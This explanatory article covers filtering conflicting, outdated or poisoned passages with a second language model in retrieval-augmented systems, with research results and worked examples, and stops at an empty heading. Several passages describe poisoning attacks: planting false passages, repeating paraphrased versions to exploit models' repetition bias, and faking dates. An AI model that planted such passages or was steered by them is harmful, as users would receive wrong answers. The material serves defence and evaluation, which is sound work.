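# Filtering conflicting documents with a second language model before a retrieval-augmented system answers

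## What a filtering model does between search and answer

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches for text relevant to a question and gives both to a language model, which uses them to write an answer. A model on its own has only what it learned in training, so it lacks information about recent events and the contents of private files. RAG supplies both without retraining the model. The technique dates from 2020, and the search modes of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude rely on it.

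A search can return passages that are outdated, wrong, or written to cause a wrong answer, and the model that writes the answer (the answering model) often relies on them. One defence is a second model, the filtering model, which receives the passages first and selects which ones to pass to the answering model.

### Search, filter, answer

In *SafeRAG*, a benchmark of attacks on retrieval-augmented systems, Liang, Niu and colleagues (2025) call the three parts of the pipeline the retriever, the filter and the generator.

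The retriever selects passages by their similarity to the question, without checking whether they are true. It turns the question and each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content have vectors that are close together. It then returns the passages closest to the question. In *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, a study of disagreement among search results, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) split web pages from Google Search into overlapping windows of 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). From each page, they kept the text whose vector had the largest dot product with the query's vector.

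Write q for the question and C = {P1, …, Pk} for the set of passages that the retriever returns. The filtering model picks a subset C′ ⊆ C to keep, and the answering model receives only that subset:

answer = LLM(q, C′)

Without a filter, the answering model receives every retrieved document, so C′ = C. Papers differ in their notation. *SKILL-RAG* (2025), a method for filtering out irrelevant passages, uses C′ for the passages it discards and gives the answering model the rest of C.

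Since C′ is a subset of C, filtering can't recover a gold passage (a passage that contains the correct answer) that the search missed. If the filter drops a passage that was correct and needed, which is a false removal, the answering model can make up the loss only from what it learned in training.

The filtering model can be the same model that writes the answer, called separately with a different instruction. The separate call may help even though the model could presumably sort the passages while it answers. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, found that models select evidence fairly well when told to judge each passage explicitly, but use that ability far less when simply told to answer.

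### An example with five passages

Suppose the question q is "Who won the 2003 WNBA championship?" The WNBA is the women's professional basketball league in the United States, and the correct answer is the Detroit Shock. P1 and P3 below correspond to a pair of contradictory passages about that season in *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran, 2025). P2, P4 and P5 are additions that make the filter's job more realistic.

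| Passage | Content | True? | Relevance filter | Ideal conflict filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | The 2003 season ended with the Detroit Shock's first championship. | Yes | Keep | Keep |
| P2 | The Detroit Shock won the 2003 WNBA Finals. | Yes | Keep | Keep |
| P3 | The Los Angeles Sparks beat the Detroit Shock in the 2003 WNBA Finals. | No | Keep | Remove |
| P4 | The 2003 season was the league's seventh. | Yes | Borderline | Keep |
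| P5 | The Los Angeles Sparks won the championship in 2002. | Yes | Borderline | Keep |

An ideal conflict filter removes only P3, leaving C′ = {P1, P2, P4, P5}. A system that also filters strictly for relevance might keep only {P1, P2}, and the answer would be the same.

Some mistakes are worse than others. Removing P1 does little harm if P2 remains. Removing both leaves P3 as the only passage with an answer for 2003, which makes the system worse than it would be without a filter. Removing P5 doesn't affect this question, so it isn't a false removal in the strict sense, but it is still a reasoning error because the filter has treated a statement about 2002 as contradicting one about 2003. The same error would be harmful if the user had asked which team held the title before Detroit.

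### Relevance and conflict are different tests

A relevance filter tests whether a passage is on topic. It can score each passage separately, computing r(q, P) and keeping every passage above some threshold. A conflict filter tests whether a passage is false or incompatible with the other passages, and it needs those other passages to test for incompatibility. For example, if P1 and P2 are removed from C, P3 no longer contradicts anything in the set, even though its text is unchanged.

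P3 easily passes the first test because it has the right league, year and event, and a team name exactly where the answer should be. It differs from P2 mainly in which team it names as the winner, which barely affects a similarity score. Requiring more than topical similarity doesn't help much either. Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *E2E-AFG*, trained a model to judge whether the retrieved text contains an answer at all. This check would reject P4, which has no answer, but would still accept P3, which has a wrong one.

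Researchers deliberately build test sets with passages that are relevant but false. In *Why So Gullible?*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2023) made false passages by taking a correct one and swapping the answer for another name of the same type, such as Kobe Bryant for Michael Jordan. For a harder set, they had GPT-4 rewrite passages and required the results to stay relevant to the question and still answer it. Because the false passages in these tests are made to be relevant, a perfect relevance filter would remove none of them.

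Hu and colleagues compared the two kinds of filter on 144 questions about fast-changing facts. In one setting, they mixed the correct pages with outdated pages, pages that answered a slightly different question, old pages under new dates, and fabrications. Given all the pages, GPT-5.4-mini answered 43.1% of the questions correctly. Reranking the pages by a score that combined closeness of meaning with date, and keeping only the top ones, lowered accuracy to 40.3%. Accuracy rose to 57.6% when a reasoning model filtered the pages for relevance, reliability, and whether they met the question's specific requirements. With only the correct pages, accuracy was 70.8%. Hu and colleagues' explanation is that distractors can easily match correct pages on shallow scores like the one used for reranking.

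Having the right criteria was not sufficient, though. With GLM-4.7-Flash, a weaker open model, the same filtering procedure cut accuracy from 34.8% to 19.8%.

### What counts as a conflict

*Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, a survey by Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), classifies conflicts by where the contradictory claims come from. A conflict between passages (inter-context conflict) exists when two or more passages make claims about the same thing that cannot all be true, as P1 and P3 do. A conflict with memory (context-memory conflict) exists when a passage contradicts what a model learned in training. The survey also covers contradictions within a model's own memory, which show up when the model answers rephrasings of one question differently. A filter can't act on those because they aren't in C.

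Two passages conflict only if they disagree about the same thing. P5 and P1 put different teams on top, but in different years, so they don't conflict. Cattan and colleagues test similar cases by asking whether one person could reasonably agree with all the statements at once. If so, there is no contradiction to remove. They also don't count differences of detail as conflicts, such as "April 1912" and "Wednesday 10th April 1912" for the sailing of the Titanic. The same goes for passages that are on topic but don't answer the question, such as P4 or, in the Titanic example, a passage about the ship dropping anchor at Queenstown on 11 April.

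Other researchers define conflict more broadly. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) lists six types: misinformation, inferential, temporal, granularity, perspective and ambiguity. The previous taxonomy explicitly excludes granularity. The narrower definition seems safer for a filter, because the filter deletes passages when it finds a conflict. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) makes a related distinction: when passages disagree because the question is ambiguous, the system should present the several valid answers and remove only misinformation and noise.

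A conflict can also occur within one document or among three. Gokul and colleagues include documents that contradict themselves, and triples in which the third document creates the contradiction. In one of their triples, a document states that a family always vacations somewhere tropical in winter, and another states that the family enjoys skiing every winter. Both can be true, but not if the family takes only one vacation a year, always in winter, as the third document states.

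Conflict with memory matters here because the filtering model also retains facts from its training. A model whose training data covered the 2003 season could reject P3 even if the search had missed P1 and P2. But if the facts have changed since training, the same memory can lead the model to reject a correct new passage. When its training data didn't cover the subject, the model can rely only on the passages, which is why Liang and colleagues consider conflict between passages more dangerous than conflict with memory.

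Detecting a disagreement is only part of filtering. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), a study of conflicts between a model and its context, reports that a measure of divergence between the two rises when the context is wrong but is the same whether or not the model is right. The measure can therefore indicate a problem without showing which side to drop.

### Where bad passages come from

Some bad passages are out of date. A Google search for how many countries recognise same-sex marriage returned pages that gave 35, 37 and 38, depending on when they were written. Others were honest mistakes from the start. One page in the collection of Cattan and colleagues says that season 5 of the series *Prison Break* came out on 30 May 2017, but the season started on 4 April and ended on 30 May. The rest are false passages that someone deliberately adds to the collection to cause a wrong answer, which is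 called poisoning.

P3 could be an honest mistake or a deliberate plant, and its text doesn't show which. The difference matters when building the filter because each kind of bad passage leaves different evidence. A reliable date is often enough to expose an outdated passage. The date won't expose an honest mistake, but correct accounts of the same fact will usually outnumber it. An attacker can fake both the date and the number of passages that agree. Hu and colleagues included a mixed case, old pages with refreshed publication dates, which defeats any rule like "trust the newest".

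How often search results conflict depends heavily on the questions. *Don't Pick a Winner* cites another 2026 paper's figure that 57% of web queries retrieve contradicting paragraphs. Cattan and colleagues had expert annotators review the search results for 458 queries, and the results for 182 of them (40%) contained incompatible answers. Of these conflicts, 115 were disputes of opinion or conflicting research, 62 came from outdated information, and 5 came from misinformation. Cattan and colleagues had picked queries likely to produce conflicts, so these figures don't show how often conflicts occur in ordinary searches. They also suspect that search engines already keep the worst pages out of the top ten. A company's internal collection has no such screening by default. On ordinary web questions, then, a filter will probably receive far more outdated passages than false ones.

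### "Discern and Answer" and the filters that followed

The approach dates back at least to 2023, with a method that Hong and colleagues named Discern and Answer. They took a question-answering model built on T5, a language model that is small by present standards, and added a discriminator, a single-layer classifier that labelled each passage as altered or original. They trained the two together so that the internal representation of a passage would reflect its doubtful status when the model composed its answer. They also tried prompting GPT-3.5 without the discriminator, telling it that some passages may contain wrong information and asking it to find and ignore those passages (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2024, *Discern and Answer*, conference poster). In a third variant, they added the discriminator's verdicts to GPT-3.5's prompt.

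The trained discriminator detected altered passages much better than GPT-3.5 with the prompt. With a quarter of the passages altered, 96% of the discriminator's flags were right and it caught 65% of the altered passages, compared with 32% and 51% for GPT-3.5. Passing the discriminator's verdicts to GPT-3.5 modestly raised its average accuracy on the test questions, from 40.1% to 43.9%. With 35% of passages altered, the system still did worse (28.6%) than GPT-3.5 with no passages (36.8%), largely because the discriminator missed a third of the altered ones. The discriminator also scored each passage separately, so it could not have detected that P3 contradicts P1. It had to rely on knowledge stored in the underlying model or on signs of tampering in the text.

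These results are dated because they come from older models. In the GPT-3.5 variants, every passage stayed in the context, and the model only learned which ones were unreliable. Later work sorts the passages in a separate step. Wang, Chen and colleagues, in *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff*, group similar passages into clusters and assign each cluster to a language-model agent in a debate. Gokul and colleagues test general-purpose models as "context validators" that must identify the contradictory documents in the whole retrieved set. Neither method requires the joint training that *Discern and Answer* needed, so either can be used with an answering model that is available only through a paid interface.

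## Checking whether the answering model is misled by false passages

A filter can only prevent errors that the removed passages would have caused. If the answering model misreads the gold passage even with nothing else in its context, filtering won't help. Anyone planning a filter should therefore first find out how many of the system's errors come from the other passages.

### The gold-only test

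The test requires questions with known answers and a set of gold passages for each question. The answering model answers every question twice, once from the gold passages alone and once from the gold passages plus the other passages that the search returned.

If the model answers correctly from G alone but incorrectly from G and N together, something in N probably misled it. Hu and colleagues call this distraction, and it is the failure that a filter can fix. They call a wrong answer from G alone an interpretation failure. In the WNBA example, G is {P1, P2} and N is {P3, P4, P5}. A model that answers "Detroit Shock" from the first two passages and "Los Angeles Sparks" from all five is distracted, and removing P3 would probably fix the answer.

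| Gold only | Gold plus the rest | Likely explanation | Could a filter help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Distraction | Yes |
| Wrong | Wrong | The model misreads the gold passages | Probably not |
| Right | Right | Any error in live use came from the search or from chance | No |
| Wrong | Right | The other passages supplied something useful | No, and it could do harm |

The difference in accuracy between the two runs gives a rough ceiling on what a filter can add:

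headroom = Acc(G) − Acc(G ∪ N)

A live system will usually gain less than this, because its search won't find the gold passages for every question. With the mixed set of outdated, off-target and fabricated pages described earlier, GPT-5.4-mini had about 28 points of headroom, and filtering recovered roughly half of it.

Models can also give different answers to the same prompt, so one change from right to wrong is weak evidence that a false passage misled the model. It helps to repeat each run, or at least to count the changes from wrong to right as well.

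A third run, with no passages, shows how well the model answers from its training alone. GPT-5.4 answered 48.6% of Hu and colleagues' questions correctly without search and 70.1% with OpenAI's own search tool, but only 36.1% with DuckDuckGo. Searching with DuckDuckGo was therefore worse than not searching. *Worse than Zero-shot?* (2025), a fact-checking benchmark built around misleading documents, reports a similar loss, with retrieved context lowering the accuracy of every model tested. When the models received all the documents associated with a claim, each scored below 50% on a task with two possible answers.

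None of these runs identifies the passage that caused the error. To find it, one can remove the passages one at a time and see which removal changes the answer most. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, did this for 200 yes/no questions. For a question q and a set of documents D, the most influential document is the one whose removal maximises

|P(Yes | q, D without that document) − P(Yes | q, D)|

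Naphade also asked the model, Llama-3.1-70B, which document would matter most if removed. Its answer was correct for only 26% of the questions, so asking the answering model what misled it is a poor substitute for the removal experiment. Removing one passage at a time can also miss the cause when two planted passages make the same false claim, because the answer may not change while one of them remains.

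### What TREKTRACE found

Hu and colleagues turned the gold-only test into a tool called TREKTRACE, which takes questions that a search-augmented model has already answered wrongly and works out where the process failed. It begins with a retrieval test:

1. TREKTRACE compares the web addresses of the gold pages with those of the pages that the search returned.
2. If they don't match, a language model extracts the fact that answers the question from the gold pages, usually in a sentence or two, and looks for the same fact in the retrieved pages.
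3. If the fact isn't there, another model judges whether the search queries targeted the right entity, date and fact. If they did, TREKTRACE records a retrieval failure. If they didn't, it records a pre-retrieval failure, meaning that the model searched for the wrong thing.

The post-retrieval test then runs regardless of the first test's result. The original model answers from the gold pages alone and, if it answers correctly, answers again from the retrieved and gold pages together. Because the two tests are independent, one wrong answer can count as both a search failure and a distraction. A tool that stopped at the first fault would attribute every wrong answer with a missing gold page to the search, even when the model would still have answered wrongly with that page.

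Hu and colleagues drew the questions from three existing datasets and call the combined set TREKBENCH-WILD. It contains 49 FreshQA questions that involve fast-changing facts and several steps of reasoning, 31 time-sensitive questions from InfoDeepSeek, and 64 SealQA questions about fast-changing facts. SealQA's creators had revised each question until leading models consistently failed. Of the 13 models in the main comparison, GPT-5.4 did best overall, with the 70.1% mentioned above. On the SealQA questions alone, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 56.2%.

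Hu and colleagues then analysed the failures of these two models. For GPT-5.4, 88.9% of the reviewed failures involved a post-retrieval fault and 27.8% involved a fault in the queries or the search. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 100% and 23.1%. These percentages and the reported significance levels are consistent with 16 and 5 out of 18 failures for GPT-5.4, and 26 and 6 out of 26 for Gemini. Even with such small counts, the difference between the two kinds of fault is unlikely to be due to chance, but the exact percentages could easily change with another set of questions.

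Post-retrieval failures also include misreadings of the gold pages, which a filter can't fix. Hu and colleagues attribute most post-retrieval failures to distraction and conclude that distraction is the main bottleneck, though misreadings become more common on the harder datasets.

Two doctoral students checked TREKTRACE's verdicts on 94 failures. Their agreement with the tool, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.930, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The students worked from the tool's own evidence and had to explain any disagreement, which may have raised the agreement somewhat. In the cases where they disagreed, TREKTRACE had reported a retrieval failure even though another retrieved page contained the needed information. Correcting these cases slightly improves the measured search performance and doesn't change the main conclusion.

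Hu and colleagues checked whether the reference answers were still correct before attributing errors to the system. Of the annotation errors they found, 76% were answers that had changed since annotation, and another 10% were cases where the gold page no longer supported the answer. Anyone who tests on an old question set without this check will mistake some correct answers for signs of distraction.

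A passage can also distract the model without being false. Hu and colleagues give the example of a question about who has the most Album of the Year wins. An outdated page lists Tom Coyne and Serban Ghenea as tied with four. A current page names Taylor Swift, who has the most wins among *artists*. The second page is accurate but answers a narrower question. A filter that looks only for false statements would keep it, so a high distraction rate is a reason to filter, but not necessarily for conflict alone.

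### Why false passages are hard to recognise

The simplest explanation is that a false passage need not contain any sign that it is false. If the model had only P2 and P3 and no memory of the 2003 season, it could not determine which was right, even by reading them carefully.

Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, tested how well models cope with claims of this kind. They asked a model a question with a numerical answer, recorded its answer, and told it that a named news site gave a figure equal to the true answer multiplied by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3. They then asked the question again. They ran nearly 670,000 such trials on 13 models, with 132 news sites of varying popularity and reliability.

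Let T be the true answer, P₁ the model's first answer, P₂ its second answer and C the claim. The size of the update is |P₁ − P₂|. The improvement on offer is

I = |P₁ − T| − |C − T|

which is positive when the claim is closer to the truth than the model's first answer was. Suppose the true answer is 100 and the model first answers 150. A claim of 100 offers an improvement of 50, and a claim of 300 offers −150. A discerning model would move a long way for the first claim and very little for the second. Ashkinaze and colleagues call the rank correlation between update and improvement "truth discernment". Its maximum is 1, and 0 means no relationship.

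The scores ranged from −0.25 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 0.22 for GPT-5, with most models close to zero. Models that started with a wrong answer and changed it moved further from the truth in 22.1% of all trials and closer to it in 21.3%. In another 8.2% of trials, the model gave up a correct answer.

Models that score near zero on this measure still show some resistance to the claims. A model that adopted every claim outright would usually score below zero, because the wildest claims would produce the largest updates. These models also kept correct answers fairly often, at rates from 53% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 92% for GPT-5.

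A model's prior knowledge seems to matter a good deal. Across 65 combinations of model and dataset, the models with more accurate first answers also made better updates (a correlation of 0.58). This fits the idea that models judge a claim largely by comparing it with memory. But people add retrieval mainly for subjects the model doesn't know well, where memory is least useful for detecting a false passage. The evidence for this first explanation is fairly strong, although the experiment gave the model only one claim at a time and no second passage to check it against.

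*Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) reports that retrieved context can override correct knowledge from training. Another common explanation for this behaviour is that training teaches models to follow whatever is in their context, but none of these experiments tested this by varying the training.

Naphade reports that larger models shift their answers less in response to documents, but his main comparison is hard to trust. He gives an average shift in probability of 0.075 for DeepSeek-R1-8B and 0.0074 for Llama-3.1-70B, a tenfold difference. The second figure is close to the change in Llama's *average* probability of answering yes, in which shifts towards yes and towards no cancel out. His separate curve, fitted to ten models, predicts a shift of about 0.18 for a model with one billion parameters and 0.12 for one with 70 billion, and this decline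 of a third seems more believable.

The remaining explanation is that models use shortcuts instead of judging reliability. Experiments have tested several of these directly, and the results vary a lot by shortcut.

### Repetition, popularity and order

The best evidence is on the effect of repetition. Naphade's dataset, GroupQA, has 1,635 contested yes/no questions, such as whether nuclear power counts as renewable, and 15,058 web documents that take one side or the other. For 200 randomly chosen questions, Naphade gave each model up to ten passages that all opposed its initial answer. The passages either came from different documents or were paraphrases of a single document. The table shows how often each model changed its answer.

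| Model | Different documents | Paraphrases of one document |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |

All four models gave ten paraphrases of one document more weight than ten separate documents, although a careful reader would give the paraphrases about as much weight as the original alone. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and three quarters of the web documents were rated as weak evidence, so cleaner prose might explain part of the effect. But with only one or two passages, Llama-3.1-70B responded more to different documents. The paraphrases had the larger effect only as more passages were added, which suggests that repetition is the cause.

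The effect shrank when models began with one passage from each side. They then changed their answers less often, and different documents regained the advantage for Llama-3.1-70B, though not reliably for the smaller models. Because GroupQA uses contested questions, it measures persuasion and can't show whether a changed answer was a mistake.

Other work supports the result. In *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, Östling and Kurfalı (2026) cite their earlier finding that models favour repeated statements. They also cite a 2026 study by Schuster and colleagues in which repetition led models to prefer unknown or unreliable sources over credible ones. Instructions in the prompt didn't remove that bias, but additional training reduced it. An attacker can exploit the bias by planting several versions of the same passage.

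In the experiment by Ashkinaze and colleagues, the size of a model's update correlated slightly more with the source's popularity (0.07) than with its reliability (0.03), but both correlations are tiny. Models barely respond to the source, at least when it is only named, so the result doesn't show that they defer to famous websites.

Part of the problem is that the models' updates don't closely follow their own ratings of sources. When Ashkinaze and colleagues had the models rate each site before updating, the ratings correlated moderately with the real ones (0.41), but the updates correlated only 0.46 with the models' ratings. Larger and newer models showed better truth discernment and kept correct answers more often, but they were no better at favouring reliable sources. The newest model in the study was GPT-5, so this may not hold for later ones.

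Labels can have a much larger effect when they are blatant. In a controlled version of their benchmark, Hu and colleagues swapped the source names of true and fabricated pages without changing the text, and accuracy fell by 23.6 points. Some of the fabricated pages had come from obviously suspicious addresses, such as "totally-real-news.info", which a competent attacker wouldn't use.

The order of the passages seems to matter little. Llama-3.1-70B was 3.5% more likely to keep its initial answer when the supporting passage came before the opposing one. Hu and colleagues moved the page with the correct answer to the beginning, middle and end of a long context and found no significant difference, although they used only 64 questions and the distractors were all outdated pages. Shuffling the passages is easy, but it won't replace a filter.

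### Noticing a conflict and acting on it

Östling and Kurfalı used made-up facts to test whether a model reports that its passages disagree. They inserted two sentences into a collection of real news articles. Each sentence named a different person for the same role, such as the original lead vocalist of an invented band. The two sentences were usually in different languages, drawn from Chinese, English, German, Russian and Turkish. They then asked the model for the person's name.

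Each of the 12 models answered 2,400 such questions with about 1,000 words of context, and another 2,400 with about 25,000 words. No model gave both names in more than 1% of its answers at either length. GPT-5.2 gave both names in none of the short cases and 13 of the long ones, and almost always chose just one.

These figures somewhat exaggerate the problem, because the prompt ended with "Answer with only the full name", which leaves little room to report a disagreement, and the reasoning models ran at their lowest effort setting. When Östling and Kurfalı dropped that instruction in a smaller set of runs, models reported more conflicts but still left a large majority unmentioned. Since the people and organisations were invented, neither name was true and the models couldn't rely on memory. Their choice often depended on language instead. Most models were biased against the Russian sentence,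 and models tended to prefer the sentence in the same language as the question.

Models detect conflict much better when asked to look for it. The models in Naphade's study detected it at least 89.8% of the time and matched each document to the side it supported at least 76.2% of the time. Östling and Kurfalı cite a harder test by Lovering and colleagues (2025), in which the best models found about 60% of inserted contradictions when told to search for them. The improvement from asking fits Hu and colleagues' finding that models judge evidence better when told to do so, and it is another argument for a separate filtering call.

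A model can also detect a contradiction in its evidence and still act on the planted claim, which *Cordon-MAS* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes as a "monitoring-control gap". Confidence is not a safeguard, because *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* found that misleading passages made models express wrong answers more confidently, even when those passages were only part of the context. A test of the answering model therefore has to score its final answers, not just whether it noticed the contradiction.

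### Whether reasoning models still need the help

*Towards Safer RAG* (2026) is more optimistic, finding that reasoning models are much more robust to misinformation. It argues for "System 2" reasoning, psychology's term for slow, deliberate thinking. It also measures the gap between detecting misinformation and being influenced by it, which Yu and colleagues also describe.

This seems to contradict Hu and colleagues, who found that distraction was the main problem for two reasoning models running at high effort. They acknowledge that other results differ from theirs. Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026) found that reasoning models did as well with added noise as with gold passages alone. In NoisyBench, a benchmark by Lee and colleagues (2026), distracting text lowered accuracy on SealQA by only about 1%.

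The studies disagree partly because they count different things. Hu and colleagues report a share of *failures*, and distraction could cause most of a model's few remaining errors even if the model resists nearly all false passages. The 16 post-retrieval failures inferred above for GPT-5.4 came from 144 difficult questions, which is consistent with a usually robust model.

The choice of models explains little of the rest. High reasoning effort raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 25.7 points both with search (from 44.4% to 70.1%) and without it. The benefit of searching therefore didn't change, which makes the gain with search weaker support for the System 2 argument than it appears. High effort increased the benefit of searching for Gemini 3.1 Pro and reduced it for Claude Opus 4.6. Reasoning probably helps, but it doesn't make a model immune. In *Worse than Zero-shot?*, the reasoning model o4-mini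 was the most robust model tested, but retrieved context still lowered its accuracy.

Two of the more pessimistic studies provide little evidence for or against reasoning. Östling and Kurfalı used the lowest effort settings. Naphade found that step-by-step reasoning barely changed the models' answers, but he asked for the reasoning after the model had given its first answer. A model may just justify the answer it has already given, so this isn't a fair test of thinking before answering.

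The task matters more. Hu and colleagues chose facts that change quickly, and many of the correct answers postdate the models' training, so the models couldn't check them against what they had learned. Models can often check stable facts this way, and Ashkinaze and colleagues' findings suggest that this makes a real difference.

The evidence is clearest for the type of false passage, because Hu and colleagues varied it while keeping the questions and the model the same. GPT-5.4-mini scored 6.3 points lower than with gold pages alone when the distractors were all outdated pages, and 36.8 points lower when they included fabrications and old pages with new dates, with no indication of where each page came from. The number of distractors was similar in both cases. The NoisyBench result concerns SealQA, the source of the hardest questions in TREKBENCH-WILD, so difficult questions alone don't make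 a model easy to distract. Much of the apparent disagreement about reasoning models probably arises because studies test different distractors.

The gold-only test therefore helps someone decide whether to build a filter only to the extent that the passages in N resemble the false passages their system is likely to retrieve. A company whose collection mostly contains superseded policies should test with those, and may find that filtering barely helps a strong reasoning model. In the outdated-only setting, filtering lowered GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy from 64.6% to 62.5%, a difference of three questions. If outsiders can add documents to the collection, the test should also include fabricated passages, written in the style of the real ones and repeated in several versions.

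## Finding contradictions among the retrieved passages

A conflict filter has to find a contradiction before it can decide which passage to drop. Gokul and colleagues split detection into three tasks, which are deciding whether a set of passages contains any conflict, naming the type of conflict, and listing the passages involved. In the WNBA example, a complete result would be that there is a conflict, that it is between separate passages, and that P3 is incompatible with P1 and P2. Without the list, the filter can't tell which passages to consider removing.

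They distinguish three types of contradiction:

- A self-contradiction is within one passage. One document in their test set puts the basketball player Tyler Scott among his league's five best scorers of all time, and the next sentence denies it.
- A pair contradiction is between two passages, like P1 and P3.
- A conditional contradiction arises between two passages only in light of a third, as with the family that takes one vacation a year.

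Some contradictions between two passages also take several steps to notice. *MAGIC* (Lee, Lee and Kim, 2025), a benchmark of conflicts between two texts, includes an example in which one text places Novo Jardim in the Brazilian state of Tocantins. The other places it in Mato Grosso, which it describes as a neighbour of Tocantins. To see the conflict, a model has to work out that a town in one state isn't in the neighbouring one.

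### The cost of comparing twenty passages

Suppose the search returns 20 passages. The filter can check them one at a time, in pairs, in triples, or all together in one call.

| Passages per call | Calls for N passages | Calls for 20 | Text to read | Contradictions out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | N | 20 | 1× | All those between passages |
| Two | N(N − 1)/2 | 190 | 19× | Those that need a third passage |
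| Three | N(N − 1)(N − 2)/6 | 1,140 | 171× | None of the three types |
| All | 1 | 1 | 1× | None in principle |

Every passage and every pair is part of some triple, so the 1,140 calls alone would cover all three types. But with passages of 512 tokens, the filter would process about 1.75 million tokens per question. Checking pairs would take about 195,000 tokens, and a single call on the whole set about 10,000. Gokul and colleagues consider even the 190 pairs impractical with a large language model because of cost and delay. Running the calls in parallel would reduce the delay but not the cost.

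Using a natural language inference (NLI) model greatly reduces the compute needed to compare pairs of passages. An NLI model is a small classifier that labels whether one text entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another. It takes only two texts at a time, so it can't find conditional contradictions. It can find self-contradictions if the system splits each passage into sentences and compares those.

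Checking the whole set in one call takes little compute, but the model has to find a few incompatible sentences among thousands of words without being told which to compare. Two studies suggest that this is hard. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) tested four models on 24 cancer-research papers. GPT-5 was statistically indistinguishable from the experts on the structured questions, but finding contradictions within full papers was one of the models' most persistent weaknesses. *MAGIC*, by Lee and colleagues, found that models detected fewer conflicts as the texts got longer, and that their ability to locate the conflict fell more sharply. Neither study compared one large call with many small ones on the same search results, so it is uncertain how much worse a single call would perform in a RAG system.

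### How well four older models did

Gokul and colleagues tested the single-call approach on 1,867 synthetic sets of documents. They built the sets from documents in HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require information from several sources, and left 700 sets unchanged. Of the other 1,167 sets, 491 had a self-contradiction, 356 a pair contradiction and 320 a conditional one.

To create a contradiction, Claude 3 Sonnet picked a sentence from a document, wrote its opposite, and extended that into a paragraph. The paragraph was added to the same document to create a self-contradiction, or to the set of documents as a separate document to create a contradiction between a pair of documents. For the conditional type, the model wrote three new documents on the topic.

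They then tested four models with two prompts. The basic prompt asked whether the documents contained conflicting information, and the other added an instruction to think step by step. In the table, precision is the share of flagged sets that had a conflict, and recall is the share of conflicting sets that the model flagged. The last column is the share of sets without a conflict that the model flagged, which can be calculated from the other figures and the number of sets.

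| Model | Prompt | Precision | Recall | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Basic | 0.901 | 0.296 | 5.4% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Step by step | 0.951 | 0.566 | 4.9% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Basic | 0.913 | 0.036 | 0.6% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Step by step | 0.948 | 0.344 | 3.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Basic | 0.916 | 0.535 | 8.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Step by step | 0.987 | 0.198 | 0.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Basic | 0.812 | 0.010 | 0.4% |
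| Llama 3.1 8B | Step by step | 0.699 | 0.301 | 21.6% |

The most accurate combination of model and prompt, Claude 3 Sonnet with step-by-step reasoning, scored 71.0% but still missed 43% of the conflicts. Always answering "yes" would have scored 62.5%, the share of sets that contained a conflict. Only one other combination, Llama 3.3 70B with the basic prompt, beat that baseline, at 67.9%.

Step-by-step reasoning helped Claude 3 Sonnet, which found almost twice as many conflicts with slightly fewer false alarms. Llama 3.3 70B raised far fewer flags, both correct and false, and its accuracy fell sharply. The smaller Llama went from flagging almost nothing to flagging a fifth of the sets without conflicts. A prompt that helps one model may therefore not help another.

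Pair contradictions were by far the easiest to detect. Llama 3.3 70B found 89% of them with the basic prompt, and Claude 3 Sonnet found 83% with step-by-step reasoning. Detection rates for self-contradictions ranged from under 1% to 46%. Gokul and colleagues rank self-contradictions as generally the hardest, with conditional ones in between. But Claude 3 Sonnet's overall recall with step-by-step reasoning implies that it found about 44% of the conditional contradictions, so they were about as hard for it as self-contradictions.

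The conditional results are also the least trustworthy. Two expert annotators reviewed 140 of the contradictory examples and recognised a conflict in only 17 of the 40 conditional ones, compared with 84 of the 100 others. Gokul and colleagues take this as a sign that the contradictions are subtle, but some of the examples may not be contradictions. In one published example, the first two documents are identical descriptions of an abstract painter, so no third document could make them incompatible. That may be a copying error in the paper, but if many of the conditional examples are faulty, some of the models' apparent misses were correct answers.

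The models did worse on the other two tasks. The best score for naming the type of conflict was 40.1%. If the test used all 1,167 conflicting sets, answering "self-contradiction" every time would have scored 42.1%. Gokul and colleagues measured how well a model located the conflict with Jaccard similarity, which is the number of documents in both the model's list and the correct list divided by the number in either. If the correct list is {P1, P3} and the model returns {P3, P4}, the score is 1/3. The best average was 0.624, or 0.727 when the prompt named the type of conflict. These scores overstate the models' ability, because every set in this task contained a conflict and the prompt implied as much.

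Most models also did better when the contradiction concerned an important statement rather than a minor one. With the basic prompt, Claude 3 Sonnet was 18.8 points more accurate when the conflicting documents were far apart in the list, but step-by-step reasoning reduced the gap to 0.7 points. Longer false paragraphs were somewhat harder to detect, perhaps because the contradictory sentence made up less of the text.

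### What has changed with newer models

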